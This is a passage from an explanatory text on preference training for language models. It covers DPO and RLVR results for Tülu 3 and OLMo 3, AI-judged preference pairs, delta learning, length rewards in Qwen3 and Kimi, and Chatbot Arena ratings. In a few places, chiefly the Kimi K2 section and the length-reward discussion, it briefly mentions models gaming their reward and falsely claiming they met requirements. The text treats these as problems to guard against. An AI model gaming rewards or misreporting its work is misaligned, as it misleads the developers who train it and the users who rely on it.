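Chat win rates rose most, by 19 to 23 points for Tülu 3 and 9.5 for OLMo 3. Math scores usually rose too. The exception is the 405B Tülu 3, which lost 3.5 points on MATH after DPO and then gained back more than that with RLVR.

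Knowledge scores changed less. DPO raised MMLU by 2 to 4 points for Tülu 3 and left it about the same for OLMo 3. The models reason in writing before they answer MMLU questions, so a gain may come from better reasoning rather than new facts. PopQA depends more on recall, and Tülu 3's scores on it barely changed or fell.

On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, DPO added 8.3 points to the 8B Tülu 3 and only 0.5 to the 70B. The 70B started much higher, but the training data also differed, since only the 8B model trained on about 20,000 pairs aimed at this skill. For each of these pairs, GPT-4o loosened one requirement in a prompt, and an answer to the looser prompt became the rejected answer to the original. Both models trained on another 65,530 pairs with the types of requirements IFEval uses, so some of the improvement reflects practice for the test.

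Some scores fell after preference training. Tülu 3's average on six safety tests dropped from 93.1 to 87.2 for the 8B model and from 94.4 to 89.0 for the 70B model. OLMo 3's IFEval score fell by 3.3 points after DPO, and the score for the 7B version of OLMo 3 Think fell by 2.0.

Reinforcement learning, the final stage of OLMo 3's training, undid some of what DPO had added. It raised the model's score on IFBench, a harder test of following precise instructions, from 34.4 to 68.1. But the chat win rate fell from 78.6 to 74.2 after 750 steps in the original release. When the developers continued to 2,300 steps for version 3.1, it fell to 69.1, the same as after SFT. DPO may still be useful even when the win rate gain is lost, because Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped more when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model.

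### How much of this could be noise or tuning

Ettinger and colleagues measured how much a model's scores vary when it is retested. The standard deviation was about 0.2 points for MMLU and PopQA, 0.9 for IFEval and 1.2 for AlpacaEval. OLMo 3's change of 0.1 points on MMLU is therefore within the noise, while its 3.3-point drop on IFEval is probably real.

Scores also vary when the same training is repeated with a different random seed. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on the Tülu 3 70B model with three seeds, and the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. DPO raised the average by 3.6 points, from 72.6 to 76.2.

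The gains also took a lot of tuning. One experiment applied several training methods to the same preference data, starting from an early model that averaged 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered the average to 55.2, and the better of two PPO runs reached 55.5. Another version of DPO divides each answer's log ratio by its length, so that long answers don't dominate. Its six runs averaged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the settings.

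The team chose its final method and data partly by average score on the benchmarks in the table, so the results show what preference training can add after a careful search. A developer who ran DPO on a good dataset without such a search might gain nothing.

### How an AI judge makes the pairs

Tülu 3's main process for making preference pairs has four steps:

1. The developers choose a prompt, either one already used in SFT or a new one.
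2. Four models, drawn at random from a pool, each answer it.
3. GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. A program averages the four ratings. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and the program picks the rejected one at random from those that scored lower.

If the four answers average 4.75, 4.5, 3.25 and 2, the first is the chosen answer and any of the other three could be the rejected one. The pair records only which answer scored higher, so DPO treats a rejected answer that averaged 4.5 the same as one that averaged 2.

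Tülu 3's final preference datasets had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B, well below the RLHF Book's round figure of a million. Some pairs included an answer from the Tülu 3 SFT model, and including these on-policy pairs raised the average score. New prompts also helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. With 64,000 prompts, 383,000 pairs worked about as well as 64,000.

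The choice of judge made little difference to average scores. The researchers had five language models label answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o.

### Human labels compared with AI labels

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13B model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets and tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks. The table shows six of the datasets.

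| Dataset | Who judged | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
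| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Public voters | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

UltraFeedback gave the best overall result, 2.9 points above the best human dataset. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The two AlpacaFarm sets are the most similar to each other. The one labeled by GPT-4 scored 0.7 points higher than the one labeled by humans, but it had twice as many pairs, and neither raised the average score much.

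The rating method can matter as much as the choice of judge. With the same UltraFeedback answers, averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness led to a benchmark score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 for a single overall rating. HelpSteer's raters also scored several qualities separately, which may be why the dataset nearly matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the data.

Training on the public votes gave a low average score mainly because the safety score fell sharply. On instruction following, it scored almost as well as training on the version of UltraFeedback with a single overall rating (50.8 against 51.1), with a third as many pairs. The instruction-following score includes two versions of AlpacaEval, whose AI judge may favour models trained on another AI judge's preferences.

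None of the 14 datasets changed factual knowledge scores by more than a point. Ivison and colleagues conclude that existing preference data improves chat and style more than it improves factual knowledge. They also found that PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average when both used the same data, with the largest gain in coding.

Lambert and colleagues later took the prompts from existing datasets, including NVIDIA's human-labelled HelpSteer2, and used their own process to generate and rate new answers. Training on the new versions gave better scores than training on the originals. This does not show that AI judges are better, because the new answers also came from newer models.

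These results suggest that developers can get most of the benchmark gain from preference training without paying people to compare answers. People still contributed indirectly. Real users wrote many of Tülu 3's prompts, people wrote some of its SFT answers, and OpenAI had presumably trained GPT-4o on human ratings.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

AI-labelled datasets usually rely on strong models to write and judge the answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that developers may not need strong models for either task. They hypothesise that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the delta), even if it can already write answers as good as the better one.

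One experiment applied DPO to the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model, which scored 76.0% on GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B (75.7%) wrote all the chosen answers, and Llama 3.2 1B (44.4%) wrote all the rejected ones. Nobody checked which answer in a pair was better; the researchers assumed the larger model's answer usually was. DPO raised the 8B model's score to 81.5%, higher than that of either model that wrote the answers. SFT on the 3B model's answers, by contrast, made the 8B model worse.

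The evidence from a weaker pair of models is more striking. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2% on GSM8K, almost 10 points below the 8B model being trained, and its 0.5B partner scored 39.2%. Training on their answers still raised the 8B model's score to 79.8%.

The best combination preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It raised the average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's own preference data, which had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o ratings. However, Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only in its average score. It scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the 31.2 of the model being trained, so some of the gain in mathematics could come from learning from a model that is better at it.

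The researchers also relabelled this dataset with GPT-4o, which preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave a slightly lower average benchmark score of 62.9. For benchmark scores, labelling by model size without reading the answers worked as well as using a strong judge.

A simpler experiment shows why the absolute quality of the answers matters so little. Llama 3.2 3B normally averages 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The DPO loss rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the model learned to add more headings instead of stopping at three.

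Geng and colleagues prove a version of the idea for a simple classifier, which sorts points into two classes by drawing a boundary. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the boundaries of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher line up with the correct one, where 1 is perfect. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The useful part of that movement is

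$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

If a student is 80% accurate and its teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, their alignments are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The useful part is then $0.28 \times 0.35$, or about 0.10, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. With the same teachers and a 95% accurate student, it falls to 0.007.

The teachers' mistakes also push the student in wrong directions, and training helps only if the useful part is larger. When a problem has many dimensions, the teachers' mistakes rarely line up with the student's. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs in this example would improve the student.

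Language models are more complicated than this classifier, and a quality gap between paired answers doesn't always help them. When the researchers paired answers from Qwen models of different sizes, scores rose with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's 5-point scale, then levelled off. Training the 8B model on answers from the 72B Qwen model paired with answers from the 32B or 14B one made it worse. DPO lowered the probability of both answers, which probably did harm because both were much better than what the 8B model could write.

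The Allen Institute then used the method for OLMo 3. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7B Think model's DPO stage used about 200,000 delta-learning pairs. OLMo 3 Instruct, which answers without first writing out its reasoning, used about 260,000 pairs, including some judged by a GPT model. Ettinger and colleagues also adjusted answer lengths in the Instruct pairs to encourage brevity. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses the Instruct data for a model with a different architecture and ends that model's training after DPO.

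### Why perfect comparisons can still mislead

Delta learning shows that comparisons can improve a model, but not that they lead to the best model a developer could train. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) argues that comparisons sometimes cannot produce that model, even with unlimited data and raters who never make a mistake.

They treat post-training as teaching a model which of its existing strategies to use. A model often can't identify in advance which strategy a problem needs. Suppose it can't distinguish between three problems, so it has to use the same strategy on all of them. The table adapts the researchers' example, and higher values mean better answers.

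| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The careful strategy is best overall, but a rater who compares answers one problem at a time prefers the direct answer to the careful one on problems 1 and 2. Standard RLHF in effect gives the best strategy on each problem 2 points, the next 1 and the worst 0, then adds up the points. The direct strategy gets 4 points, the careful one 3 and the shortcut 2, so training favours the direct strategy.

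A better algorithm would not solve this. If the careful strategy's value were 0.1 on every problem, each comparison would come out the same, but the direct strategy would actually be the best. The data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for every base model and every method of learning from comparisons, there is a goal of this kind on which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show how often real tasks come close to it.

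Disagreement between raters could supply some of the missing information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the direct answer on problem 1 about 52% of the time if the gap were 0.1, and 71% of the time if it were 0.9. With enough judgements, a developer could tell the two cases apart. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify that real disagreement follows this formula, and prove that the difficulty remains under another plausible formula.

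A more practical remedy is to collect some scores as well as comparisons. In theory, collecting scores in proportion to $\log^2 m$ is enough to keep the loss within a fixed factor. The four grades that Meta's raters used for Llama 2 provide a little score information. GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 contain more, but the developers discard it when they turn the ratings into pairs.

When answers can be checked, RLVR avoids the problem because it uses scores from the start. If the values in the table are the chances of solving each problem, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then over many attempts the careful strategy averages 0.9 and the direct one 0.67. If the careful strategy succeeded only 10% of the time, it would average 0.1. Rewards for different problems are on the same scale, so training can add them up and find the better strategy.

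Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF has done less for reasoning than RLVR has. Models that reason well often backtrack, stopping to recheck a step. Backtracking is usually unnecessary, so it makes most answers a little worse to read, but it sometimes corrects an answer that would have been wrong. For each of 50 questions, the researchers found two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. Human raters might mind backtracking less, and the experiment did not train a model on these preferences.

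DPO raised the OLMo 3 32B Think model's score by 4.5 points on AIME 2025 and by 6.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, which shows that preference training does not have to suppress reasoning. One reason may be that in delta learning the developer always chooses the stronger model's answer, even on prompts where the weaker model did better, instead of judging each prompt separately. In the example above, the developer would choose the careful answer every time.

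To do this, the developer has to know beforehand which model is better on average. Benchmarks can show this for mathematics and code, but someone would have to score travel plans or long research reports.

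## Qwen3 and Kimi: combining rewards for correctness, length and general quality

OLMo 3's final round of reinforcement learning made the model much better at following precise instructions but lowered its chat win rate. Any developer who trains one model for several purposes faces such trade-offs. The Chinese companies Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, have described in some detail how they handle these trade-offs.

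### Qwen3's four stages

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models that can answer in two ways. In thinking mode, they write out their reasoning before the answer. In non-thinking mode, they answer at once. Alibaba trained the largest ones in four stages:

1. SFT on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. Alibaba left out problems that an older Qwen model could solve without reasoning, and kept this stage short to leave more for reinforcement learning to improve.
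2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with automatic checks. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
3. More SFT, called thinking mode fusion, which taught the model to answer without reasoning when a flag in the prompt asks for it. To protect the skills from stage 2, the stage 2 model itself wrote the thinking examples.
4. General reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, such as following instructions, using tools and answering open-ended questions.

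The general stage uses three types of reward. The first comes from fixed rules. For example, if a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points, a program can count them. Such rules are precise and hard to exploit.

When a question has a known answer that can be worded in many ways, Alibaba gives an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a reference answer and asks it to score Qwen3's answer by comparing the two. A correct answer written as a full sentence therefore doesn't lose points for its format, which could happen in OpenAI's InstructGPT tests.

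For requests with no reference answer, such as one for a poem, Alibaba trains a reward model on human preference data, as OpenAI and Meta did, to make answers more helpful and engaging. This reward can cover almost any request, but it can also reflect raters' biases, including their preference for longer answers.

Alibaba thus balances its aims mainly by matching rewards to tasks. Mathematics answers need to be correct but not engaging, while the reverse is true of poems. However, training on any of these tasks changes the same parameters, so it can still affect the others.

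### What the last two stages gained and cost

Alibaba tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 after each of the last three stages. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for thinking mode and the second for non-thinking mode. Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns and in several languages. Of Alibaba's own tests, LengthCtrl measures whether the model writes to a requested length, and ToolUse measures whether it calls tools correctly.

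| Test | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 / 88.5 | 93.8 / 92.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 / 78.4 | 85.0 / 83.2 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 / 65.2 | 73.0 / 70.7 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 / 84.9 | 73.5 / 87.3 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 / 73.2 | 85.5 / 86.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 / 86.7 | 90.9 / 85.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 / 28.5 | 81.4 / 31.0 |
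| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 / 31.1 | 65.7 / 31.3 |

In thinking mode, the last two stages together added 12 points on IFEval, 22 on ToolUse and 7 on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers. They also lowered scores by 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. Alibaba's researchers suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skill at hard problems. They write that they accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

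The AIME loss is probably too large to be sampling noise. The test has only 30 problems, but Alibaba ran each one 64 times, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 1.2 points. Alibaba reports only one training run, though, and repeating the training might shift the scores further.

Most of the AIME loss, 1.9 of the 2.4 points, came during mode fusion, before the reward model trained on preference data was used. More than half of the LiveCodeBench loss came in the general stage, so that reward model could have contributed to it. But the reward model was only one of three types of reward in that stage, and the table doesn't show its separate effect on any score. The gain on IFEval, for example, probably came more from the fixed rules.

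Thinking mode scores 50 points higher than non-thinking mode on AIME but only one point higher on Arena-Hard. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard's AI-judged win rates would have little reason to train the model to reason.

The trade looks good for most users. The AIME loss is less than one competition problem in 30, while 12 more prompts in every 100 get an answer that meets all their requirements. Someone who uses the model mainly for hard mathematics might disagree, and none of these tests measures whether people get more done.

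Alibaba has released newer models since this table appeared in May 2025, and some developers now teach instruction following earlier. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, reports scores after each of four stages of mid-training, the step between general pretraining and post-training. Its developers added instruction data during mid-training, and the base model reached IFEval scores usually seen only after post-training. Mid-training can therefore produce part of the gain that Qwen3 made in its last two stages, before any preference training.

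### A reward for shorter answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems tends to make a model's reasoning longer. This often helps on hard problems, but it also makes every answer slower and more expensive. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe how Moonshot added a reward for length. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each gets a length score that depends on the shortest and longest in the group:

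$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(i) - \mathrm{len}_{\min}}{\mathrm{len}_{\max} - \mathrm{len}_{\min}}$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(i)$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, including its reasoning. The length reward is $\lambda_i$ for a correct answer and $\min(0, \lambda_i)$ for a wrong one, so a wrong answer can be penalized for being long but not rewarded for being short. If all the answers are equally long, the length reward is zero.

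Suppose the model gives three correct answers of 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens. The 800-token answer is 400 tokens longer than the shortest, and the range is 800, so its length reward is $0.5 - 400/800 = 0$. Moonshot multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds the result to the correctness reward. The table uses an illustrative weight of 0.2 and gives 1 point for a correct answer.

| Tokens | Length reward if correct | Length reward if wrong | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
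|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1,200 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Moonshot's algorithm compares each answer's total reward with the average for the same problem. When all three answers are correct, the average is 1.0, and the answers differ from it by +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The points for correctness cancel out, so on a problem the model always solves, training only makes its answers shorter.

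The limit on wrong answers matters most when the model fails every time. Without it, three wrong answers would also score +0.1, 0 and −0.1 relative to their average, and training would teach the model to guess quickly on the problems that most need thought. With the limit, they score about +0.03, +0.03 and −0.07. The longest answer is still penalized, but the 400-token guess has no advantage over the 800-token attempt.

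Some researchers would remove the remaining pressure on wrong answers too. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) criticises Moonshot's design because a model may raise its reward by writing less instead of solving more. It prefers a formula by Arora and Zanette, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives as

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\cdot\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len} - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}\right)\right)$$

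The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer gets no reward at any length. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from only the correct answers to the same problem, so a hard problem that needs 5,000 tokens isn't compared with an easy one that needs 200. For the three correct answers above, the mean is 800 and the standard deviation is 400. With $\alpha = 0.2$, their rewards are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85.

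Even with $\alpha = 1$, the strongest setting in that study, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Moonshot's formula guarantees this only if the weight is below 2. At a weight of 3, a correct answer of 1,200 tokens would score $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, lower than a wrong answer of 400 tokens.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) trained two versions of a 1.5B model, one with a length reward for every answer and the other with a length reward only for correct answers. The second version was more accurate and wrote less. When wrong answers could earn the length reward, a short wrong answer could score about as high as a long correct one, which weakened the incentive to shorten correct answers. This result supports Moonshot's choice to give wrong answers no bonus for being short, but it doesn't show that penalising long wrong answers does harm.

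A length reward can also cut reasoning that the model needs. In a first experiment for *Think Right* (2025), favouring shorter answers sharply reduced accuracy along with length, so the researchers made the penalty gentler and adjusted it to the difficulty of the problem. *DeepCompress* (2025) reverses the reward on hard problems, where longer attempts are more likely to include at least one correct solution. At Moonshot, Du and colleagues found that a length penalty slowed learning early in training, so they began without one and added it later.

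### Turning a long reasoner into a short one

Moonshot also tried to shorten the reasoning of a model that had already learned to solve problems at length. Du and colleagues compared four methods:

- Averaging the parameters of a long-reasoning model and a short-answering one, which needs no further training.
- Sampling eight answers to each problem and running SFT on the shortest correct one.
- Running DPO with the shortest correct answer as the chosen one. The rejected answers are longer ones that are either wrong or correct but at least 1.5 times as long.
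- Running a second round of reinforcement learning with the length penalty and a much lower limit on answer length.

The DPO method produces preference data without a rater. Of the three correct answers in the example, it would label the 400-token answer as chosen and the other two as rejected. The pairs reflect the developer's preference for brevity, and they include a correctness check that most human comparisons lack.

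The second round of reinforcement learning gave the best scores for the number of tokens used. The long-reasoning model scored 77.5 on AIME, and the best short-reasoning model scored 60.8. This drop is much larger than Qwen3's, but Moonshot deliberately cut a lot of the reasoning, and the short model still did far better than most models of the time that answered without long reasoning.

### Kimi K2 as its own judge

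Six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model for chat and tool use. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2's reinforcement learning combined many more kinds of reward. Tests scored its code. Programs checked whether its answers followed instructions about length or style, a language model judged whether they followed vaguer instructions, and a further check looked for false claims that an answer had met a requirement. Another model marked factual sentences that the text given to K2 did not support.

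For creative writing and open-ended questions, Moonshot had K2 judge its own answers, a method it calls self-critique rubric reward. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, and a copy acting as critic compares them in pairs using three sets of rubrics. The resulting ranking supplies the reward. The first set of rubrics describes the general qualities Moonshot wants in an assistant, the second is meant to block known ways of gaming the reward, and the third, written by Moonshot's data team, covers particular kinds of request. The critic must apply some rubrics but can decide how much weight to give the others for each prompt.

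Preference data has a different role here than in InstructGPT. Moonshot used a mix of public and in-house preference datasets during SFT to train K2 to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, K2 then compared its own latest answers. This kept the judgements on-policy without weekly batches of human comparisons like Meta's.

A fixed critic could lose accuracy as K2's answers changed, like the reward models in the over-optimisation experiments. Moonshot therefore kept training the critic on problems that can be checked automatically. If K2 tries to solve an equation twice and gets it right once, a program can identify the correct attempt, and the critic can learn from that. Moonshot thinks this also makes the critic better at judging essays.

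The theory is plausible but hard to assess, because the report doesn't compare K2 with a version whose critic stopped learning. Getting better at spotting algebra mistakes may not help a critic recognize a dull essay. Since the critic and the writer are the same model, they probably make many of the same factual errors, so the critic could miss a wrong date.

K2's results are at least consistent with a strong effect on style. It scored 85.0 on the creative writing part of Arena Hard 2.0, against 68.5 for Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's top model. On the hard-prompts part, K2 scored 54.5 and Claude scored 59.7. An AI judge decided these comparisons too, and Moonshot gives no scores from before the self-judging began.

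In the report, the base model answered 35.3% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly and the finished model 31.0%, while the MMLU score rose from 87.8 to 89.5. The base model's SimpleQA prompt included five worked examples, so the drop may come from the test conditions rather than forgetting.

To control length, K2's developers replaced the k1.5 formula with a maximum number of tokens for each type of task. Training cuts off and penalises any answer that exceeds this budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it would treat the 400-token and 800-token answers in the earlier example alike and penalise only the 1,200-token answer. A budget limits length without rewarding the model for shortening answers that already fit. However, the developer has to know how many tokens a task needs, because a limit that is too low cuts off good answers.

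Moonshot also borrowed the extra training term from InstructGPT's PPO-ptx, but computed it on examples it selected by hand for quality rather than on pretraining text.

### One model or two

Even well-chosen rewards can conflict when a model has to serve two kinds of user. Junyang Lin, one of Qwen3's core contributors, explains in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (March 2026) that developers reward a model that answers directly for being brief, quick and exact about format, because companies use it for repetitive jobs such as labelling and rewriting text. They reward a thinking model for spending more tokens on hard problems and exploring alternatives.

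Lin says that merging the two without carefully selecting the data usually gives results that are "mediocre in both directions". The reasoning becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less crisp, less reliable and more expensive. He admits that the Qwen team did not get everything right in balancing the merger with the quality and variety of its training data.

The Qwen3 table shows only half of the loss in performance Lin describes. It includes the thinking model's scores before the merger, but no scores for a model trained only to answer directly, so it can't show whether the merger made the non-thinking mode worse than it could have been.

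In July 2025, three months after releasing Qwen3, Alibaba went back to separate models for thinking and direct answers. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal and noted that the two versions came out a day apart. Lin says many business customers still wanted a cheap, fast model that was easy to control, and that separation let each team solve its own data problems. He offers no usage figures, but his account is a rare case of a developer changing course because of how customers used a model rather than because of a benchmark. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) shows that Alibaba kept the split for its next vision models, preparing different training data for the thinking and non-thinking versions, though it still divided reinforcement learning into a reasoning part and a general part.

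Other developers have kept trying to combine direct answering and reasoning in one model. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a direct model and a reasoning model separately from the same base and then merging them. The developers warn that a merged model can confuse its modes and write long reasoning when it should answer directly. To address this, they trained it further on prompts paired with both a reasoned answer and a direct one, so that the difference between the answers depended only on the requested mode.

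Moonshot moved in the opposite direction from Alibaba, from a non-thinking model, K2, to a single model with thinking and instant modes (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). K2.5's successor, Kimi K3, launched in July 2026 with maximum thinking effort as the default, and Kimi (2026) promised to add low- and high-effort settings later. Lin thinks a good merger of the two modes needs a smooth range of effort like this, ideally with the model choosing the level itself.

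Developers can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match a larger one's probabilities for each token. Alibaba did this for most of its smaller Qwen3 models instead of putting them through all four stages. Starting from the same 8B model, distillation raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6 in 17,920. Because the smaller models learn to imitate the larger one, they also pick up its balance between correctness and style, including any habits it learned from preference data.

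### Letting the user set the effort

An effort setting lets the user control part of the balance between correctness and length. In Qwen3, the user sets a limit on the reasoning. When the model reaches it, the software stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. Qwen3 was not specifically trained to answer from unfinished reasoning, but it could do so once it had learned to respond both with and without reasoning. On mathematics, coding and science tests, the largest Qwen3 model's scores rose steadily as the limit increased.

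The developers of *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained their model to plan for a limit instead. Each training prompt asks for a certain number of tokens of thought, such as 2,000 or 4,000, and the reward falls with the distance from that target:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\lvert l_{\text{target}} - l_y\rvert$$

Here $l_y$ is the actual length. For example, if $\alpha = 0.0001$ and the target is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, and so does one of 1,000. The penalty makes length predictable, but it also rewards the model for continuing to write after it has solved the problem if the answer is still shorter than the target.

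Thinking does not always improve a model's answers. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find information in very long texts, the 32B Qwen3 averaged 93.7 without thinking and 91.0 with it. Alibaba's researchers suspect that reasoning interferes when a task only requires looking something up. In a single informal test, Willison asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and the thinking model planned every part carefully but drew a worse picture than its non-thinking counterpart.

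Effort is also different from verbosity, which is how much the user has to read. Most length penalties count the reasoning and the answer together, so a model can learn to generate fewer tokens while its final answers stay as long as before. Qwen3's general stage rewarded the model for obeying users' requests for shorter answers. The model scored 73.5 on LengthCtrl in thinking mode and 87.3 in non-thinking mode, which suggests that reasoning makes such requests harder to follow. LengthCtrl measures only how close the text comes to the requested length, so an answer can get full marks even if it leaves out something the user needed.

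## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: public votes compared with benchmark scores

Chatbot Arena scores chat models using votes from the public, whereas AI judges supplied most of the chat scores for Tülu 3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one answer or a tie. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

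Developers often quote their Chatbot Arena rank, which gives them a reason to train models to win votes. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place, but it was not the version Meta had released.

### From votes to ratings

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving a hidden score to each model rather than to each answer. It reports these scores on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten:

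$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Expected win rate, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64 of every 100 decided votes. The formula also gives expected results for models that have never been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A should win about 76 of every 100 decided votes against C.

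Arena ratings from different periods are comparable only if people keep asking for similar things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retired early keeps a rating it earned mostly on English requests. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks was changing, produced a different final ranking than keeping all four.

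Arena gives less weight to votes on models that appear often, and it improved this method in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The weighting corrects for uneven numbers of votes, but it can't show how a retired model would do on newer requests. The July update widened the ratings' confidence intervals, so more models now share a rank.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

In August 2024, the group that ran the site explained in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) how it separates style from the rest of an answer. Like the length-controlled AlpacaEval, it adds terms for style to the regression:

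$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. It then normalises these values so that the features' effects are comparable.

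Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one normalised unit longer should win about 56% of the time.

Five models shared sixth place before the correction. The table shows where they ranked after it.

| Model | Before | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
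| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

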